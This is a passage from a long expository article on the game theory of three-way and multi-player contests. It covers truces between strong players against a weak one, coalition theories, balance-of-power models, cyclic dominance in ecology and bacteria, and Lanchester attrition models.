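C has an advantage only as long as A and B fail to cooperate, and both could do better by eliminating C first and fighting each other afterwards. With accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 and a random firing order, a truce in which both aim at C raises A's chance of winning from 29.0% to 43.4% and B's from 34.8% to 48.1%. C's chance falls from 36.2% to 8.5%.

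### The truce as a prisoner's dilemma

The table shows how A and B fare under each combination of targets. C aims at A throughout.

| | B aims at C | B aims at A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A aims at C | A 43.4%, B 48.1% | A 24.2%, B 54.1% |
| A aims at B | A 48.3%, B 28.8% | A 29.0%, B 34.8% |

A and B each do better by breaking the truce, whether or not the other keeps it. They therefore end up in the bottom right cell, although both prefer the top left one. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

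The chances of winning under a truce are simple to derive. C wins only if it hits A before either A or B hits C, which happens with probability c/S, and then beats B in the final duel. Otherwise A and B fight the duel. This gives

- a/S for A
- b/S × (1 + c/(b+c)) for B
- c/S × c/(b+c) for C.

For the accuracies above, the last formula gives 8.4%, and the 8.5% that Amengual and Toral report seems to be a rounding error. A's chance of winning equals its share. B's is higher than its share because C keeps shooting at A. C's is always less than half its share, and far less than half when C is very weak.

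Compared with open fighting, the truce is worth ac/(S(a+c)) to A and bc/(S(b+c)) to B. Both amounts are positive whatever the accuracies. A's gain from breaking the truce is

a/S × (a/(a+c) − a/(a+b)),

and B's is

b/S × (b/(b+c) − b/(a+b)).

Both are positive whenever C is the weakest player, so every random-order truel with three different accuracies puts A and B in a prisoner's dilemma.

B can also cheat more mildly by holding fire and leaving C to A. In the example, B then wins 50.1% of the time, A 37.0% and C 12.8%. B would win only 44.4% of duels against A, so it has reason to delay that duel while C might still hit A. A has no such reason to delay, because C is shooting at A. If A and B did cooperate against C, A would probably do most of the shooting.

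### A truce against a very weak player

The next table keeps A at 1 and B at 0.8 and makes C progressively weaker. The gains are in percentage points.

| C's accuracy | Truce gains A / B | Breaking it gains A / B | C wins without a truce | C wins under a truce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 14.5 / 13.4 | 4.8 / 5.9 | 36.2% | 8.4% |
| 0.2 | 8.3 / 8.0 | 13.9 / 14.2 | 18.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 2.6 / 2.5 | 21.5 / 21.5 | 5.3% | 0.2% |
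| 0.01 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 24.0 / 24.0 | 1.1% | 0.01% |

A and B can gain from a truce only what C would otherwise have won. As c shrinks, the gain to each approaches c/S, which is C's share. The gain from breaking the truce approaches ab/(a+b)², which is close to 25 percentage points when A and B are nearly equal, because once C is almost harmless, whoever eliminates the other strong player will almost certainly win. With c = 0.05, B's chance of winning would fall from 45.8% to 21.8% if B kept the truce and A broke it, while a truce that both kept would gain B only 2.5 points.

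A very weak player therefore has little to fear from such a truce, although it also has little to lose. This assumes that shooting at C uses a turn that A or B could have spent shooting at the other. A great power can often deal with a minor threat using forces it doesn't need against its main rival. If A and B could attack C with spare capacity, neither would have to trust the other, and even a gain of half a percentage point would be worth taking.

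Simultaneous fire increases both what A and B gain from a truce and what either gains by breaking it. The conditions under which a weak player does best also give its opponents the strongest reasons to betray each other. With accuracies of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, C was the sole survivor 61% of the time. If A and B both shoot at C until it is eliminated, C's chance drops to 0.2%, while A's rises from 21% to 27% and B's from 10% to 31%. But if one of them breaks the truce while the other keeps to it, A can raise its chance to 65%, or B can raise its own to 72%.

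### When threats can hold a truce together

So far, each player has ignored what the others did earlier when choosing a target. If A and B remember past shots, they can agree to a truce that ends for good as soon as either of them shoots at the other or fails to shoot at C. After that, everyone goes back to targeting the strongest opponent. This threat is credible because targeting the strongest opponent is itself an equilibrium.

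Whether the threat deters A depends on how often A misses. With probability a, a shot at B hits and A gets the easier duel. With probability 1−a it misses, the truce collapses and A loses what the truce was worth. Comparing the two, A keeps the truce if

a(b−c)/(a+b) ≤ (1−a)c/S,

and B keeps it if

b(a−c)/(a+b) ≤ (1−b)c/S.

A player who never misses can't be deterred in this way, because a player they betray never gets to shoot back. With accuracies of 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the truce fails. Halving all three accuracies satisfies both conditions and makes the truce an equilibrium, though open fighting remains one too.

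When C is very weak and the two strong players are about equal, the truce holds roughly when each strong player's accuracy is no higher than C's accuracy divided by its own. If C is a twentieth as accurate as A, and B is 80% as accurate as A, the truce holds only if A hits at most about 6% of the time. Cooperating against a minor opponent would therefore be very hard for rivals who could destroy each other with a single attack. It would be easier in a long contest where any single attack probably fails, provided that each rival can see whom the other is attacking.

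### Holding fire until the weakest player shoots

Strategies that depend on past moves also allow an equilibrium in which the two strong players hold fire and make the weakest player, C, shoot, which can reverse the usual result. Suppose A never misses, B hits 90% of the time and C hits 80%, and they fire in the order B, A, C. A sole survivor gets 1 and everyone else gets 0. If all three hold fire in succession, the truel ends and everyone gets 0.

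In the ordinary equilibrium, B shoots at A immediately. If B hits, C shoots first in the final duel against B and usually wins. If B misses, A eliminates B and then has a 20% chance of surviving C's only shot. Overall, A wins 2% of the time, B 16.5% and C 81.5%.

The other equilibrium goes as follows:

1. B holds fire, and A then does the same.
2. C has to shoot, since a third pass would leave everyone with nothing. It aims at B 82% of the time and at A 18% of the time.
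3. If C shoots at A and misses, B holds fire again and the sequence repeats.
4. If C shoots at B and misses, B shoots at A with probability 45% and otherwise holds fire.

A holds fire because C will probably eliminate B, which leaves A with the first shot in the duel. If A shot B itself, it would survive C's reply only 20% of the time. C is willing to aim at B because a miss may provoke B into shooting at A, which would help C. C has the same chance of winning whichever target it chooses, so it has no reason to depart from the 82:18 mix. As a result, A wins 75.3% of the time, B 16.5% and C 8.2%.

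B wins 16.5% of the time in both equilibria, so it gains nothing from the restraint on which the arrangement depends. B could also shoot at A in the first round with any probability, and the players would still be in equilibrium. This creates a range of equilibria in which A's chance of winning runs from 2% to 75.3%, and the theory gives no reason to favour either end. The example proves that the weakest player's advantage isn't inevitable among rational players, but it gives little reason to expect A and B to spare each other.

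The conditions are also restrictive. When B fires first, A second and C last, A must be perfect or nearly so, and an accuracy above 0.5 is enough for C. A similar equilibrium exists for the order A, B, C if C is accurate enough. If the players can pass indefinitely and the truel never ends in a forced peace, the firing order no longer matters, but C must still be a good shot.

A very weak third player can't be trapped like this. With c = 0.05, A could eliminate B on its first turn and survive C's reply 95% of the time, so A has no reason to wait. The trap also works only if C places no value on surviving alongside the others, since otherwise it could pass.

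### Enforceable agreements

Bossert and colleagues ask what would happen if the players could make binding agreements. The players are the same perfect shots as before, and each wants first to survive and then to have few surviving opponents. To find stable agreements, they use the core, which is the set of outcomes that no group of players can reject in favour of something better for all its members. In one version, the alpha-core, a group can reject an outcome only if it has a single plan that guarantees its members something better whatever the outsiders do. In the other, the beta-core, the group needs only to have a better reply to each thing the outsiders might do.

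When all three players fire simultaneously, an agreement by all of them to hold fire is in both the alpha-core and the beta-core, however many rounds there are. It is the only outcome in the beta-core, but the alpha-core may contain one other, in which the sole survivor is a player whom neither opponent regards as its main enemy.

The third player's ability to retaliate protects it here. If players 1 and 2 plan to shoot player 3, player 3 can shoot player 1 in the same round, and player 1 would then have preferred a truce among all three. Players 1 and 2 can't guarantee that both will survive, so they have no safe way to reject that truce.

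A fixed order removes this protection. Player 1 can shoot player 3 before player 3 has a turn, and players 1 and 2 then stop shooting. Both prefer this to having all three alive, so a general truce is never in the core of a sequential truel. In a one-round truel, the only stable outcome is that player 1 survives with whichever opponent it dislikes less.

That partnership is unstable if there are more rounds. Player 1 can end up alone by shooting its partner first and its main enemy second. The main enemy has a reason to cooperate, since dying players in this model prefer to leave fewer survivors. If both opponents regard player 1 as their main enemy, no outcome is stable and the core is empty. Otherwise, the only stable outcome is that player 1 survives alone.

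Without enforcement, holding fire is not an equilibrium in any of these truels. In the last round, a player who shoots improves its position, and the players can foresee this from the start. Bossert and colleagues still think a general truce is plausible in a simultaneous truel with several rounds if the players can talk to each other. If one player broke the truce by shooting another, the two survivors would shoot each other in the next round and nobody would be left, which the defector likes less than peace. If two players broke the truce by shooting each other, the third would win.

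These results concern three players who never miss. If C hit only one time in twenty, it could still retaliate, but the threat would be much weaker, and A and B might well accept that risk to eliminate C. An enforceable agreement between A and B would then solve their prisoner's dilemma at C's expense. A weak party may therefore gain or lose from better means of making agreements, depending on whether it is strong enough to be included in them.

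### Why a weak partner can be attractive

In a truel, C can only hope that A and B will fight. Sociologists who studied groups of three, or triads, gave the weakest member a more active role as a partner for one of the others. Theodore Caplow's 1956 theory of coalitions in triads assumes that stronger members can control weaker ones, that everyone wants to control as many others as possible, and that a coalition's strength is the sum of its members' strengths.

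Suppose the strengths of A, B and C are 4, 3 and 2. A can control either of the others separately but is weaker than the two combined. B can already control C, so B would gain nothing from an alliance with A, and A would dominate it. If B allies with C instead, B dominates C and the pair controls A. C controls nobody alone, so it gains from an alliance with either of the others. A would like to ally with C to prevent B and C from combining. Caplow therefore expects C to ally with either A or B, and the two strongest never to ally with each other.

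In 1961 Gamson presented a more general theory, consistent with Caplow's, that covers groups of different sizes. Members of a coalition expect to divide the winnings in proportion to the resources they bring. Everyone therefore prefers the winning coalition with the smallest total resources, because their own resources make up the largest fraction of that total. If A, B and C have strengths of 4, 3 and 2, B expects 3/5 of the winnings in an alliance with C but only 3/7 in one with A. C expects 2/5 with B and 1/3 with A. B and C prefer each other because A would expect a larger share, so they form the coalition.

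According to Gamson, the theory explains the results of Vinacke and Arkoff's experiments on three-person groups, whereas the game theory of the time offered no basis for describing how coalitions really form. In *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (1978), Shenoy later restated both sociologists' theories mathematically, treating coalition formation as a game in its own right and using the core as one of two ways to predict the result.

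The prospects of a very small C depend on the gap between A and B. If the three strengths are 49, 47 and 4, B and C together have 51 and can defeat A. Under Gamson's rule, B would expect 92% of the prize in an alliance with C, against 49% in one with A. C would get 4/51 of the prize, or 7.8%, which is almost twice its share of total strength. C might get much more by bargaining hard, since any two of the three can win and each strong player needs C as much as C needs it.

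If A, B and C have strengths of 55, 41 and 4, A can defeat the other two combined, so it needs no partner and B gains nothing by allying with C. A very small player gains from this kind of rivalry only if the gap between the two strong players is smaller than its own strength. For example, if C has 4% of the total and every possible split of the rest between A and B is equally likely, with neither of them weaker than C, C's support decides which of them wins in only about 4.5% of cases.

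### Coalitions that turn on their own members

Caplow and Gamson leave out what happens to a coalition after it wins. In the 4, 3, 2 example, B and C defeat A, which leaves C alone with the stronger B. If nothing binds them to each other any longer, B could attack C next.

*Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) models contests in which a coalition with more than half of the total power can eliminate everyone outside it. Its members can't make binding promises to spare each other afterwards, so a new majority may form within the coalition and eliminate the rest. A coalition is self-enforcing if no group inside it is both strong enough to take over and itself safe from a further takeover.

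Take three politicians with powers of 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so any two of them have a majority. But consider each pair after it has eliminated the third politician:

- In the pair 3 and 4, the politician with 4 has more than half of the remaining 7 and eliminates its partner.
- In the pair 3 and 5, the politician with 5 does the same.
- In the pair 4 and 5, so does the politician with 5.

The weaker member of every pair can foresee this and refuses to join, so nobody can assemble a majority against the third politician, and all three survive. More generally, Acemoglu and colleagues write that two-person coalitions are almost never self-enforcing under simple majority rule, while coalitions of three or more can be. They infer that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

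As in the truel, the weakest player is safe because the strong players fear each other, but here the result is peace instead of a fight. B protects C because only C's presence stops A from dominating B. This holds equally when C is tiny. With powers of 49, 47 and 4, if B helped A eliminate C, A would then eliminate B. With 55, 41 and 4, A has a majority alone and eliminates both of the others.

The result depends on a bare majority being enough to win. Suppose that eliminating someone requires 60% of the remaining players' combined power, perhaps because defending is easier than attacking. The politicians with 4 and 5 units have 9 of the 12, enough to eliminate the one with 3. Afterwards, the politician with 5 has only 56% of what remains and can't eliminate the one with 4. The two strongest can therefore trust each other and eliminate the weakest. Under simple majority rule, two strong players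 with exactly equal power would also be safe from each other.

This agrees with the calculation for truces held together by threats, in which A and B could cooperate only if neither was likely to destroy the other in a single attack. A weak party is in more danger when the strong parties can't easily defeat each other than when they fear each other.

### States that no winning coalition needs

Political scientists have studied the same problem among countries. In a 1989 book on the balance of power, Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish two kinds of stability. An international system has system stability if no state risks losing its sovereignty. It has resource stability if power and wealth can shift only because some economies grow faster than others. Van Belle explains in *Balance of Power and System Stability* (1998) that if every state keeps its resources, every state also survives, but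 states can survive while resources change hands.

In one model of conflict between states, a coalition with more than half of all resources can overcome the remaining states. A state is essential if at least one such coalition would lose its majority without it. Essential states can secure their survival because another state may need them as partners. The others can divide up an inessential state's resources without losing a partner they might need.

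A threatened essential state can save itself by giving up some of its resources. Suppose A, B and C have 49, 47 and 4 units of resources, and A and B are planning to attack C. C can offer one unit to A, which brings A to exactly 50. B and C together also have 50, so neither side can overcome the other. B now has to protect C, because if A obtained any of C's remaining three units, it would have a majority and could conquer B next. A would gain nothing by helping B take all three. C has given up a quarter of its resources but survives.

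If there are three states and none has half of the resources, all three are essential, because any two together have a majority that neither has alone. A small state loses this protection if another strong one appears. With resources of 38, 30, 27 and 5, any two of the three larger states have a majority, and no coalition needs the smallest to win. The smallest state therefore has no value as an ally, even though its share is slightly larger than C's in the previous example.

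Niou and Ordeshook (1990), in *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, show that a balance of power can protect every state even if nobody enforces agreements. They compare the setting to the frictionless planes of introductory physics, so the result shows that such a world is possible, though the real one may differ. Inessential states may also be safer than the basic model implies, because they keep their resources if the other states can be counted on to form a coalition against any aggressor, whether or not the victim would be useful to that coalition. But the balance can fail if attackers have a technological advantage, some economies outgrow the others, or old friendships and rivalries stop countries from switching sides.

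The theories differ most over a very small third party. The table applies each theory to a C with 4% of the total, first when its two rivals are closely matched and then when one rival can defeat the other two parties combined.

| Theory | Strengths 49, 47, 4 | Strengths 55, 41, 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random-order truel, no truce | C wins 7.7% of the time | C wins 7.7% of the time |
| Random-order truel, A and B keep a truce | C wins 0.3% of the time | C wins 0.4% of the time |
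| Gamson | C allies with B and gets 7.8% of the prize | A needs no partner and C gets nothing |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Nobody is eliminated | A eliminates B and C |
| Ordeshook and colleagues | C can secure its survival | A can eliminate B and C |

In the truel, C's chances hardly depend on the gap between A and B, because shots can miss and even a much stronger player may lose. In the coalition theories, the stronger side always wins, so a shift of a few units of strength from B to A takes C from safety to ruin. Real rivals can rarely measure each other's strength to within a few percent. If A and B can't tell whether C's support would decide the contest, each has some reason to seek C as an ally, and whichever fears that C will join the other has some reason to attack C first.

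## Contests with more than three players

Adding strong players to a contest shrinks the weakest player's share but need not make it less likely to win. Suppose k strong players with marksmanship 1 and one weak player with marksmanship c fight with a random firing order, and everyone attacks the strongest opponent. As long as two or more strong players are alive, each of them has another strong player to shoot at, so nobody shoots at the weak one. It always reaches the final duel, which it wins with probability

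c/(1+c).

Its share is c/(k+c), so its multiplier is

(k+c)/(1+c),

which approaches k as c approaches zero. The truel's limit of 2 for a very weak player is the case with two strong opponents. Here are the results for c = 0.05.

| Strong players | Weak player's share | Chance of winning | Multiplier | Chance of reaching the final duel if everyone aimed at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
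| 1 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 1.0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 4.8% | 2.0 | 51% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 4.8 | 21% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.8% | 9.6 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 4.8% | 19.1 | 5% |

The multiplier gets very large only because the weak player's share falls while its chance of winning stays the same. If everyone aimed at random, a weak player in a crowd would rarely last until the final duel. Rivalry among the strong players means it always reaches the duel, but its chance of winning the contest can't exceed its chance of winning that duel. If the strong players differ in strength, the weak player's chance is an average of its chances against each of them, so it can't exceed its chance against the weakest of them.

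If a weak player's share of the total strength is fixed, it wins more often when the rest is divided among more rivals, because the last opponent standing is weaker. A player with 1% of the total wins 2.0% of the time against two equal opponents, 4.8% against five and 9.2% against ten. These figures are for contests in which the winner of each fight doesn't take over the loser's strength.

The ceiling also depends on the contest ending in a duel. If players fire simultaneously, the last strong players may eliminate each other, leaving the weak one as the sole survivor.

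### Whether the strong should leave the weakest alone

In a random-order truel, shooting at the strongest opponent is always best. With more players it may not be. Take a strong player who is about to fire in the contest above. If it eliminates another strong player, the k−1 strong players who remain split whatever the weak player doesn't win. If it eliminates the weak player, k equal players remain and each wins 1/k of the time. Comparing the two, the strong should leave the weak player alone only if

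c/(1+c) < 1/k.

The weak player is safe only while its chance of winning is below 1/k. With c = 0.05, the strong players would start shooting at it if there were more than 21 of them. Removing one strong rival achieves little when there are many, but the weak player is certain to reach the final if no one shoots at it.

Archetti works out the best targets for four players with similar but unequal skills, labelled A to D from best to worst. Each should eliminate the opponent whose removal gives it the best chance in the truel that follows, and in a truel among near-equals the worst shot does best. C therefore shoots at D to become the worst of the remaining three. B can't become the worst, but it can become the middle player by eliminating either C or D, and it prefers to eliminate C because D is easier to beat. A shoots at B, and D shoots at A. In general, each player should shoot at the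 one ranked just below it, except the weakest, which should shoot at the strongest.

The weakest player now has an enemy, so it loses part of its advantage. The next table gives each player's chance of winning when the differences in skill are tiny and every player's chance is therefore about 25%.

| Player | Everyone aims at the strongest opponent | Everyone picks its best target |
| --- | --- | --- |
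| A | 4.2% | 12.5% |
| B | 12.5% | 20.8% |
| C | 33.3% | 29.2% |
| D | 50.0% | 37.5% |

With larger differences, the order of finish stays the same. For accuracies of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, Archetti's rule gives winning chances of about 18%, 21%, 27% and 34%. D would win 45% of the time if all its opponents ignored it.

Even a very weak fourth player may be a target for the third. Suppose A, B, C and D have accuracies of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05. A and B still shoot at each other, but C does slightly better by shooting at D, because hitting D would let C enter the truel as its weakest member. D then wins 3.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% if C had aimed at A, but this is still about twice D's 1.8% share of the total accuracy. C gains only a tenth of a percentage point by shooting at D, so it might well aim elsewhere for some unrelated reason. If D's accuracy were below about 0.036, C would shoot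 at A instead.

Archetti finds some support for the rule in red deer. Several studies found that stags mostly fight rivals close to them in rank, and the most recent one he cites found that they prefer to fight the stag ranked immediately below them. This pattern has other possible explanations, such as that unevenly matched stags settle their contests without fighting. The rule's more distinctive prediction is that the weakest stag picks fights with the strongest, but weak stags fight too rarely for the data to test it.

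### Players of random skill

When a contest draws its players at random from a population with every level of skill, the best skill level depends on the number of players. In Toral and Amengual's competition of random-order truels, players who never missed won most often. In Amengual and Toral's simulations of larger contests, an accuracy of about 0.45 was best with four players, and the best accuracy fell further as the number of players grew to 50.

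The strongest-opponent strategy explains the direction of this result. The best shot among n players is everyone's first target and has to win n−1 exchanges in a row. If the players are nearly equal, the best shot succeeds once in 6 contests with three players, once in 24 with four and once in 120 with five. A mediocre player is usually not the first target, because someone better is still in the contest. That player also doesn't need to be very good in the final duel, because a long contest tends to eliminate the best shots first. A very poor shot also reaches the duel but usually loses it, so the accuracy that gives the best chance of survival falls as players are added but doesn't reach zero.

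Toral and Amengual also ran a version of their three-player competition in which the winner of each truel stays on to face two new opponents. When players fired in a fixed order, weakest first, the most common winners were players who sometimes miss, even over a run of contests.

### Choosing how strong to be

In Ferguson's game, described earlier, players choose their accuracies in turn before a random-order truel. The first picks 0.5, the second picks 1, and the third picks just under 0.5. The first player's choice is puzzling because the first player does worst and the last does best.

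Let the first player choose x. If the second player then chooses 1, the third goes just under x, and the first player ends up in the middle with a winning chance of

x/(1+2x).

This rises with x, so the first player wants to be as accurate as possible. But the second player has an alternative, which is to go just under x itself. The third player would then go just under both of them, leaving three near-equal players of whom the first is the best, with only a 1/6 chance. The second player would win about 1/3 of the time by doing this, compared with

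1/((1+2x)(1+x))

by choosing 1. The two are equal when x is 0.5. Any higher choice would make undercutting the better option for the second player, so 0.5 is as high as the first player can safely go.

With a fixed firing order, weakest first, the choices are very different. The first player to choose picks an accuracy of about 0.20, the second about 0.47 and the third 1, and they win about 27%, 30% and 42% of the time. The last to choose does best again, but this time by being the strongest. The first player fires into the air while all three are alive, so the third player has to survive one shot from the second player and, after eliminating that player, one from the first. Each shot is more likely to miss than hit. The first two players choose low accuracies because higher ones would give the third player a reason to choose an accuracy just below one of theirs. At the values they pick,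 the third player would do almost as well just below either of them.

Whether being weak helps a player therefore depends on the accuracies the others have already chosen. If two opponents have both chosen low enough accuracies, the best reply is to choose a high one.

### Populations of strong and weak fighters

Natural selection can also affect the players' strength. If animals always fought in threes, only very large improvements in fighting ability would spread in Archetti's model, as described earlier. Most populations presumably mix duels and truels, and Kontorovsky, Pinasco and Vazquez (2022), in *Random multi-player games*, calculate what happens for each mixture.

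Their population contains perfect shots and mediocre shots with an accuracy of 0.5. Each fight is a duel with probability p and a truel otherwise. The first shooter is random, a player who loses an opponent gets the next turn if only two are left, and players may fire into the air. In duels, a perfect shot beats a mediocre one 75% of the time. In truels, the pattern is reversed:

- A mediocre player facing two perfect ones wins 50% of the time.
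- A perfect player facing two mediocre ones wins 29%, compared with 35% for each opponent.

A rare perfect shot in a population of mediocre shots wins 25 percentage points more of its duels than the others do and about 4 points fewer of its truels, so it spreads if p, the share of fights that are duels, is above 1/7. A rare mediocre shot among perfect ones wins 25 points fewer of its duels but 17 points more of its truels, so it spreads if p is below 2/5. Between these values neither type can drive out the other. If a quarter of all fights are duels, the population settles at one third perfect shots and two thirds mediocre ones.

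The advantage of weakness is fairly fragile here, because mediocre players take over completely only if at least six in seven fights have a third participant.

Limiting each player's contacts narrows the range in which mediocre and perfect players coexist. When Kontorovsky and colleagues placed players on a random network with three contacts each and let them copy successful neighbours, both types survived only if between 25% and 34% of fights were duels. Mediocre players took over below that range, and perfect players took over above it. The arrangement of contacts can matter more than their number. Simulated truels on scale-free networks, in which a few members have very many contacts and most have few, favour the best shots. A weak player benefits from rivalry only if its strong neighbours can also fight each other.

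Archetti considers three types at once. When their skills are 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and 20% or 30% of fights are three-way, no type wins permanently. The three rise and fall in cycles that can take thousands of generations, so the mixture would look stable to a biologist who watched for only a few years. If an animal can hit back as soon as another attacks it, all three types can settle into truly stable proportions. Archetti offers this as one answer to the old question in biology of why selection doesn't eliminate all but the strongest competitors.

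### Circular rivalry

Biologists also use the phrase "survival of the weakest" for a different effect, which arises when each of three species can defeat one of the others and is defenceless against the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest* (Frean and Abraham, 2001) shows that the least competitive species in such a loop should have the largest population and be the least likely to die out.

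Suppose three species don't choose their targets, but A always preys on B, B on C, and C on A. If A is a slow hunter, more of B survives. B then eats more of C, which leaves fewer predators to eat A. Vilk, Mobilia and Assaf (2024), in *Non-Markovian Rock-Paper-Scissors games*, give the equilibrium for a version in which a new predator immediately replaces each prey eaten. The populations of A, B and C are then proportional to the attack rates of B, C and A respectively. If A attacks half as fast as the other two, A and B each make up 40% of the population and C makes up 20%.

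In a finite population, chance fluctuations eventually drive one species extinct, and the remaining species that preys on the other then takes over. In a large, well-mixed population, the winner is almost certainly the species with the lowest attack rate, which Vilk and colleagues call the law of the weakest. The law holds reliably in populations of more than about 100, but with fewer than about 20 individuals, the starting numbers matter instead. It can also fail if attacks come at very irregular intervals, because a few long pauses can give a species a low average rate even though it usually attacks quickly.

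The weak player in a truel is worse off than the slow hunter, since it can lose to either opponent and is not sure to defeat either one. A minor power can't count on the law of the weakest unless it has a decisive advantage over one rival and that rival has a decisive advantage over the other rival.

In *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions* (2020), Liao, Miano and colleagues tested the effect with three engineered strains of the bacterium *E. coli*. Each strain made a toxin that killed one other strain, and each was immune to the toxin of the strain it killed. Red killed green, green killed blue, and blue killed red. In separate two-strain tests, red eliminated green in less than five days and green eliminated blue by day six. Blue was the weakest, since it needed seven days to eliminate red.

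The researchers then mixed equal amounts of all three strains on plates and transferred the bacteria to fresh plates every day. Blue took over at four of the five starting densities. At the other, a small patch of green survived red's first attack, and all three strains were still present after 30 days.

Blue might have won because it killed red, the strongest strain, rather than because it was weak. To separate the two explanations, Liao and colleagues swapped the immunity genes to reverse the cycle, so that red killed blue, blue killed green and green killed red. Blue won again, although green now killed red. In both cycles, blue killed its victim so slowly that the victim had time to eliminate the third strain. Blue then faced only that victim, to which it was immune.

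Liao and colleagues ran each of these plate experiments only once per density, so the evidence for the exact conditions comes mostly from their computer model. In the model, blue, the weakest strain, usually won if the middle strain was nearly as strong as the strongest. If the middle strain was only slightly stronger than blue, the middle strain was most likely to win. The strongest strain never won from an evenly mixed start, and could win only when the strains began in concentric rings with the strongest in the centre, where the middle strain shielded it from blue. Blue was also more likely to take over in the model when it started out less common.

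A species can't easily exploit this effect through ordinary evolution. Frean and Abraham point out that selection within a species favours its most competitive members, and as these members spread, the species' population falls. They compare this to the tragedy of the commons, except that here it helps keep all three species alive.

Yu and Jack (2025), in *Learning strategies for optimised fitness in a model of cyclic dominance*, simulated a species that could adjust its behaviour as a group. They used reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts behaviour by trial and error to increase a reward, which here was the size of the species' population. The algorithm could change how readily members attacked and in which direction they moved. It increased the population by exploiting the survival-of-the-weakest effect and by steering individuals away from their predators. The species could not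 gain by wiping out its prey, because hungry individuals in the model died faster than they reproduced.

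## When fighting weakens or strengthens the winner

In a truel, the winner of a fight is as strong afterwards as before. Armies and companies usually change in strength, because they lose people, weapons or money even when they win, or take over what the loser had. The winner's losses help a weak third party, which then faces a weakened opponent in the final duel. Captured resources hurt the third party by making that opponent stronger.

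### Staying out of the first fight

Suppose three gladiators with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 fight in pairs. The stronger one wins each fight but loses as much strength as the loser had. If the gladiators with strengths of 5 and 4 fight first, the winner has 1 left and then loses to the one with 3. If those with 5 and 3 fight first, the winner has 2 left and loses to the one with 4. If those with 4 and 3 fight first, the winner has 1 left and loses to the one with 5. Whoever stays out of the first fight wins the contest. A gladiator who has to start the first fight can't win, but their choice of opponent decides which of the other two does.

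With one-for-one losses like these, A has a−b left after beating B, so C wins by standing aside if

c > a − b.

This is the same as b + c > a, the condition in the coalition theories under which C's support would decide a contest between A and B. If A is stronger than the other two combined, it can beat them one at a time in either order.

Attrition gives A and B a reason not to fight each other that they lack in a truel. If C is strong enough to beat the survivor of that fight, neither A nor B wants to start it, and all three may wait indefinitely. If C is too weak for that, A can ignore it and attack B.

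### Lanchester's square law

Kress (2020), in *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, explains that equally effective sides lose fighters one for one when a battle consists of many single combats or when both sides fire blindly into an area. But if both sides can aim, and everyone on each side can fire at once, the larger force loses far fewer fighters. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester modelled this case in 1916.

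Let X and Y be the sizes of two equally effective armies, each of which destroys the other at a rate proportional to its own size:

dX/dt = −rY, dY/dt = −rX.

The quantity X² − Y² then stays constant, because its rate of change is −2rXY + 2rXY = 0. If the armies start with x and y, and x is larger, the winner has

√(x² − y²)

left when the other side is gone. Slavík and Švígler (2026), in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*, give the general version, in which y² is multiplied by the ratio of the loser's effectiveness to the winner's. Doubling an army's effectiveness therefore doubles its fighting strength, while doubling its numbers quadruples it.

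Suppose A, B and C have 50, 45 and 5 units. If A and B fight while C stands aside, A wins with 21.8 units left and easily beats C. With one-for-one losses, A would have only 5 units left and would tie with C.

Under the square law, C wins by standing aside only if c² > a² − b². The table shows how strong B must be for C to win this way when A has 50 units.

| C's strength | B must exceed, with one-for-one losses | B must exceed, under the square law |
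| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49 | 49.99 |
| 5 | 45 | 49.75 |
| 10 | 40 | 48.99 |
| 20 | 30 | 45.83 |

If B has 49.8 units instead of 45, A has only 4.5 left and C's 5 units are enough. But a C with a tenth of A's strength needs the two rivals to be within about half a percent of each other. (The three gladiators sit exactly on the boundary, since 3² + 4² = 5². Under the square law, 5 would beat 4 with 3 left, then tie with the third gladiator.)

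Such close matches are rare. If C has 4% of the total strength and every split of the rest is equally likely, as in the earlier coalition example, C wins by standing aside in 4.5% of cases with one-for-one losses, but in only 0.2% under the square law. With the same 4%, C wins about 7.7% of random-order truels when its rivals have 49% and 47%.

Under the square law, a strong player also loses little by eliminating a weak one. A can destroy C's 5 units, lose a quarter of a unit, and still have enough left to beat B's 45.

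C can improve its odds by hiding or by choosing where to fight. In a model of guerrilla war that Kress reviews, hidden fighters aim at an exposed army that can only fire back blindly. The army needs about 1.4 times as many troops as the guerrillas to tie, so a hidden C with 5 units could beat a remnant of up to 7. Defending a narrow pass, where only the first attacker in the column can fire, helps much more. Five defenders could hold off 12 equally effective attackers, and 50 could hold off about 1,250. If A, B and C began with 500, 450 and 50 fighters, A would beat B with 218 survivors, too few to take the pass from C.

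### Joining in while the others fight

A small army that nobody is shooting at can do better by joining the fight than by watching it. Suppose A, B and C have 49, 47 and 4 units and the square law applies. If C stands aside, A beats B with 13.9 units left and then beats C.

If C fires at A from the start, while A and B fire only at each other, A and B are level when each has 23 units left. C can then stop firing and let them wear each other down, since neither can win. C keeps all 4 of its units and wins the war. This works whenever b + c > a, which is much easier to satisfy than the condition for a bystander under the square law. If A, B and C start with 50, 45 and 5 units, C's fire produces a tie in a war that A would otherwise win comfortably.

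This requires A and B to keep ignoring C while it decides the war, but A would do better to briefly turn on C and destroy its 4 units.

### When every side can choose its targets

Kress, Lin and MacKay (2018), in *The Attrition Dynamics of Multilateral War*, study what happens if every side can redirect its fire at any time. Their equation for the losses of side j is

dxⱼ/dt = −Σ αᵢⱼ θᵢⱼ xᵢ,

where xᵢ is the current size of side i, θᵢⱼ is the rate at which each of its units kills units of side j, and αᵢⱼ is the fraction of its fire that it aims at side j. The sum covers all of j's opponents.

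They call a side dominant if it can defeat all the others even when they combine against it. If all kill rates are equal, A is dominant when

a² > b² + c² + 2bc,

which simplifies to a > b + c. Beating B and C one after the other would require only a² > b² + c². The extra 2bc is the cost of facing both at once. With more players, a dominant side must likewise be larger than all the others combined.

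If kill rates differ, the condition for three players becomes

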